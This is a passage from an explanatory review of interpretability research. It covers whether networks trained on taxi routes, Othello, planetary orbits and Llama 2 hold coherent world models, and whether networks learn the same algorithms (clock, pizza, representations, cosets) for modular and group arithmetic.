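The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path on 97% of new trips, and a linear probe identified its current intersection 91% of the time. But the network failed when a few turns were changed.

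The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a street to the real map only when a route required one. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

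The compression test is strict, however. It samples 30 continuations and fails the network on a state if a single turn in any of them is too improbable after the other route. Suppose each continuation has 50 turns and the network is inconsistent on one turn in 2,000. It would then fail on more than half of the states:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{30 \times 50} \approx 53\%$$

A defender might add that people's maps are incoherent too. Someone who has driven in a city for years may sketch it badly and still find a way round a closed street. The random-walk network supports this defence. It completed 97% of its trips even when random detours replaced half of its turns, so an incoherent map does not always make a network fragile. The defence does not hold for the network trained on shortest routes, which failed on about three trips in ten when detours replaced 1% of its turns.

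The Othello result is the most surprising because the network that Lin and colleagues describe as a bag of heuristics passes nearly every test of coherence. Taken together, its rules behave almost exactly like one Othello board. The network trained on championship games has the same architecture but failed, which suggests that the difference lies in the training games. Random play covers many more kinds of position than expert play.

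### Places and dates in Llama 2

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark extended the search for world models from games to ordinary language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that their linear probes could recover the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures and events, from the activations of Llama 2. The results held across different prompts.

The probes don't show whether Llama 2 uses the coordinates to answer questions about distance, or whether its answers about many places are consistent with a single map. This matters because probes accurately decoded the taxi networks' positions on a map, yet the routes those networks produced contradicted that map.

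### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

A world model should also help with new tasks. Newton's laws, for example, explain the orbits that Kepler had described and also apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by fine-tuning a network on small sets of new examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then checking how it generalises. If the network has learned the world model, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and usually distinguish between inputs with different states.

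They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, did not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law with a comparison model that received the true state.

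Vafa and colleagues also ran their test on their own Othello networks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and checked whether a network that had learned some of the labels gave the same answer for different games ending in the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708, so learning the game had not helped. The trained network was also worse than the untrained one at separating different boards (0.624 against 0.843). That second result is harder to interpret, because a network that represents the board square by square might give similar answers for boards that differ by a few discs, though it should still give the same answer for identical boards.

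The researchers suggest that these networks learn "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often contained mistakes but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This doesn't contradict the original Othello-GPT's coherent play, because a network can track a game well without carrying that knowledge into a new task.

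*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to the way the experiment presented space and time. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with an unrelated vector for each bin. Even after training, a linear probe recovered positions from these vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, so a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, a network has little chance of finding the law of gravity.

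Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. The new networks' representations then depended on how many past positions they were given. With only the last two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.999). With 100, probes recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The second kind of network is closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's description in terms of force, and it predicted orbits more accurately.

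Failing to find Newton's law therefore doesn't show that a network has no world model. However, the evidence for both kinds of network comes from linear probes, which show what can be decoded from a network but not what it would do on a new task. The planets in these simulations also orbit a sun of fixed gravitational strength, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment.

### The name and the evidence

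Li and colleagues decoded a board from the network and showed, by editing it, that the network used it. The term "world model" was also applied more loosely, to anything a probe could decode. The term suggests general rules and coherent behaviour, but a probe doesn't test for either.

It also encourages a false choice between exploiting superficial statistics and maintaining an internal representation of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents these as alternatives and calls Othello-GPT a compelling example of the second. The later work suggests that the network maintains its board representation largely by combining rules of thumb.

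Stating the specific finding would avoid most of the confusion. It was accurate to say that a probe could read the current intersection from the taxi network trained on shortest routes, but a few detours were enough to show that calling this a map of Manhattan would have been wrong.

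## Whether networks learn the same algorithm for modular and group arithmetic

Reverse-engineering even a small network takes a lot of work, and the results are more useful if other networks work the same way. The universality hypothesis is the idea that they do. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share a general algorithm or a family of features, but can learn different members of that family.

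Much of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, which mathematicians write as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The modulus, here 12, is the number of positions on the clock. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers can check their answers to every possible question.

### Addition with waves

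Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network uses the following algorithm, where $p$ is the modulus, $k$ is a frequency and $w_k = 2\pi k/p$:

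1. It turns the input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with $b$.
2. It uses a trigonometric identity to get $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, which equals the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a similar identity to get the matching sine.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, it uses another identity to compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.
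4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, each with its own weight $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which is exactly when $c$ is the right answer. In an example with $p = 7$, $a = 3$, $b = 6$ and a single wave with $k = 1$, the ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is $9 - 7 = 2$.

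| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-c$ | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With a modulus of 113, a single wave would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. A wave of another frequency gives equally close scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds several waves, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

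The main network in the study relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and using them in place of the real logits lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is strong evidence about the form of the output. Later disputes are mostly about step 2, in which the network multiplies numbers that come from different inputs.

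### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and tested whether similar networks always learn it. Using a modulus of 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed at a constant value. The clock uses attention to multiply, so the altered network needed another method. It still placed the numbers on circles, but then used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm.

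A pizza network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

$$\text{midpoint} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies along the line at half the angle of $a+b$. The network can double that angle with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. But the distance of the midpoint from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are, and this distance carries over into the output:

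$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In the example with a modulus of 7, the extra factor for 3 + 6 is 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and the runners-up score 0.14. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the factor is 1 and the scores are the same as the clock's.

If two inputs lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the scores barely differ. A pizza network compensates by using several circles. The altered network got 32.8% of answers right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three. The standard network got 100% right with three.

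Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings, using the average cosine similarity between the gradients. The pizza algorithm treats both inputs alike, so it should score near 100%. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mainly on how far apart the inputs are, as in the pizza formula.

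| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Standard attention (clock) | 33.4% | 0.85 |

When the researchers kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, and some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. A modest change to the architecture therefore changed the apparent algorithm, even with the same task and training set.

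The comparison between clocks and pizzas also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had embeddings that met the researchers' standard for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%. The other embeddings formed lines or looping shapes like Lissajous curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Lissajous curves consist of waves with a different frequency along each axis, so some of these networks may still use waves, but the study doesn't establish that.

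### A group with six elements

Addition on a dial is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. One element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has another that undoes it. When combining three or more elements in a given order, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

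Another group consists of the six ways to rearrange three cards: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or move all three round in a cycle (two ways). Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on the order. Mathematicians call this group $S_3$. The corresponding group for five cards, $S_5$, has 120 elements.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. One representation of $S_3$ comes from placing the cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A cycle rotates the triangle by a third of a turn in one direction or the other, and a swap reflects it. Each movement can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. A simpler representation, called the sign, assigns −1 to each swap and 1 to the other three elements. Both representations are irreducible,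 which means they don't split into smaller ones.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In the triangle representation, the trace is highest for the element that changes nothing.

| Rearrangement | Trace | Cards left in place |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 3 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle | −1 | 0 |

A subgroup is a smaller group within a group. In $S_3$, the two rearrangements that leave card 3 in place form a subgroup. Applying the same further rearrangement after each gives a coset, which here is the set of all rearrangements that put card 3 in one particular place.

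### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks combine the elements of any finite group by means of representations. Their algorithm turns the inputs into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies these to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, the element that changes nothing, so the trace is at its highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

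They analysed a network with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of $S_5$. Traces from the sign representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation (the counterpart of the triangle) explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 dimensions, the number these two representations need. The researchers also recovered the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer, and removing the standard representation's part of that signal raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

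Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks of two architectures on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm, which supports weak universality. But 50 networks trained on $S_5$ from different random starting points did not all learn the same representations, or even the same number of them. Most often, a network learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others as well or instead. They took this as evidence against strong universality.

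In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and found a different algorithm. In their account, a neuron helps check one fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves card 1 to place 3.

In an example with three cards, the first rearrangement moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves the card in some place to place 3. If the two places are the same, card 1 ends up in place 3. Suppose the neuron receives 1, 0 or −1 from the first rearrangement, depending on where card 1 goes. From the second, it receives minus the number for the place whose card moves to place 3. The sum is zero exactly when the places match. Each rearrangement's contribution depends only on which coset it belongs to.

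A ReLU neuron passes on only positive sums, so it misses about half of the mismatches. A second neuron with the opposite signs detects those. With enough such neurons, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. For over 99% of the neurons, activity varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most cases it was almost constant within each coset. Deleting the neurons that lacked this pattern didn't change the accuracy of 126 of the $S_5$ networks. The researchers also replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both kinds of mismatch. The average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

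Both papers rest on much the same observations:

| Observation | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The logits follow the traces | The network computes the trace of a matrix product | The network counts the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ have in common |
| The weights concentrate on a few representations | The embeddings store the matrices | Weights that are constant on cosets show the same concentration |
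| $\rho(ab)$ is recoverable from the hidden layer | The network multiplies the matrices | Not replicated, except for the sign |
| Removing these components ruins performance | The matrices do the work | The cosets would predict this too |

In the three-card group, the logits can't show whether a network counts shared cosets or multiplies matrices. The elements $ab$ and $c$ share one coset of this kind for every card that both move to the same place. The number of such cards equals the number that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which is always one more than the trace. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change a network's answers, so the two kinds of network would behave identically. Researchers have to look at the neurons to tell them apart.

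Neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons tied only to related subgroups, the average was −0.2%, even though these neurons often shared a representation. This favours cosets as the unit of the computation. The disagreement also shows that two careful teams can interpret the same weights differently, even when they can test every input.

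### An explanation that proves its own accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network carries out the matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues required a neuron's inputs to cancel on the right coset, but many sets of weights meet that condition, including some that would do the task badly.

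The triangle's matrices always move corners onto corners. If a representation only rearranges a set of vectors in this way, Wu and colleagues call the set a ρ-set, after the symbol for the representation. In their unified account, what each input contributes to a neuron depends on where that input's matrix sends one vector of the set. Such a neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai's team had found. It is also constant on cosets, because all the rearrangements that send a given corner to the same place have the same effect on the neuron.

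For each representation it uses, the network adds a term for every pair of vectors $s$ and $t$ in the set:

$$\text{score}(c) = -\sum_{s,\,t} s^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}c\,b^{-1})\,t\;\cdot\;\text{ReLU}\big(r\cdot(s-t)\big)$$

The vector $r$ is the same for all pairs, and the ReLU gives each pair a fixed weight. If the corners of the triangle are at distance 1 from its centre, $s^{\top}t$ is 1 when $s$ and $t$ are the same corner and −½ when they differ. Pairs of identical corners have zero weight, so they can't lower the score. For the right answer, $c = ab$, the matrix in the middle changes nothing, so every other pair adds half its weight, the most it can add. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves at least one corner onto another, and pairs that now coincide subtract their full weight.

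This also explains a puzzling result in Chughtai and colleagues' paper. Two of the representations of $S_5$ have four dimensions, but networks learned one of them far more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the representation learned more often and 10 for the other. With one neuron per pair of vectors, their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Their program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others in the idealised network, and how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. An input counts as proved correct if the margin is larger than that difference.

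Running the network on all 14,400 inputs would also establish its accuracy, without any explanation of how it works. A good explanation should therefore give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than running every input.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
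| Cosets alone | 0% | Not given |

The average for ρ-sets combines two distinct groups of networks. About half of the 100 networks got guarantees close to 100%, with 45 at or above 95%, and the others got 0%. In many of the failures, the team found specific departures from the explanation, such as missing pairs or a vector $r$ that varied from pair to pair. Wu and colleagues therefore say they understand only about half of these networks, all of which were trained on one group with one architecture.

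A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because turning an informal description into a proof involves choices that may be needlessly pessimistic. All 100 networks had the coset pattern, even though the proofs based on it failed. This is the reverse of causal scrubbing, where a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

The study also weakens some of the earlier evidence for the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions, such as the switch to absolute values, on a network they knew could not follow that account, and the results went in the same direction as Stander's.

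### One algorithm at a higher level

Other researchers have tried to defend universality by describing the algorithm more abstractly. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. The first remainder allows 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the second allows 2, 7 and 12. Each of these sets is a coset, and only 7 is in both. This doesn't work with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no factors besides 1 and itself.

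McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on a dial where the order of the numbers depends on the frequency. With a modulus of 7, a wave of frequency 1 that peaks at 2 is positive on 1, 2 and 3. A wave of frequency 2 with the same peak is positive on 5, 2 and 6, which are neighbours on a dial that advances in steps of 4. The only number in both runs is 2, which is the answer to 3 + 6 modulo 7.

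If a few overlapping runs are enough, a network needs few frequencies. The team proved that with $m$ randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight and a modulus of $n$, the right answer leads by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ (here just a number) if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

According to the formula, a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth of the maximum score requires 6 frequencies for a modulus of 113 and 9 for a modulus a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs. In many networks of one to four layers, the team could also replace the neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy.

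A second paper from the same group compares the shapes that clock and pizza networks form in their activations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the finding that most first-layer neurons add one wave for each input:

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi)$$

The shifts $\phi$ and $\psi$ vary from neuron to neuron. If they are equal within each neuron, two numbers determine the input to every neuron with frequency $w_k$. These numbers, $\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k a)+\sin(w_k b)$, are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, four numbers are needed and the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring. The pizza's disc is a flattened image of that torus, so the disc and the torus belong to one family.

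The team then examined the pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs in both networks at the frequency examined, so the supposed clock also contained a pizza disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed the torus instead.

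The evidence for one family is good, but "the same algorithm" is a stronger claim than the measurements support. When the team applied Zhong's two measures to many networks, the constant-attention and standard networks overlapped substantially, and neither measure always distinguished them. But the differences were statistically significant, and the difference in gradient symmetricity was very strong on the team's own scale. In an appendix, the researchers infer from these measures that neither kind of transformer is simply adding vectors. They also found some neurons in the standard networks that respond to the combined sum, as the clock requires. It seems fairer to say that attention moves a network gradually away from a pure pizza algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues had already allowed for hybrids.

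### What the broader claims still rule out

A description broad enough to cover every network might exclude nothing. The definition of an approximate coset comes close to this, because it allows a run as long as the whole dial. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron that follows a wave is active on an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds no evidence once researchers have found the waves. The team adopted the concept after a stricter one failed. They had expected exact cosets wherever the modulus had factors, but often only one of the frequencies the networks learned fit this expectation.

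One kind of network doesn't follow the prediction about the number of frequencies. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns every available frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number sharply. McCracken and colleagues limit their claim to networks with either change, and say they don't know why the number drops. They also conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but they hadn't tested any groups between the simplest (modular addition) and the most general (permutations). They treat Stander's result as a refutation of the matrix account, although Wu's team had shown that the two descriptions partly coincide.

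Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean learning one shape or any linear projection of it. Taken literally, this is far too permissive, since even a single point is a projection of a torus. But they also make a stricter prediction, that the first layer should use two dimensions per frequency if the shifts match and four if they don't. A network that consistently used three would be evidence against this prediction.

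Three papers from 2026 make firmer predictions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains, neuron by neuron, how the random starting weights of a two-layer network determine which frequencies it learns. This accounts for the failure of strong universality and means researchers could predict a choice that had seemed arbitrary. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the theory from modular addition to all finite groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, and identifies which parts still hold for other groups. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* goes further by computing, before training begins, where training on group tasks will end up. Because the prediction comes first, researchers can't adjust its definitions to fit what the network learned.

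Periodic features also appear outside the usual architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that combines these features through trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures. This supports weak universality for networks trained on this task alone.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that learned arithmetic alongside much else. To answer questions such as which month comes six months after August, the model uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours instead of a separate circular mechanism for each. This weakens the main practical reason for wanting universality, which was that researchers could use circuits found in small networks to learn what to look for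 in large ones. Networks trained on similar tasks could still learn the same algorithm.
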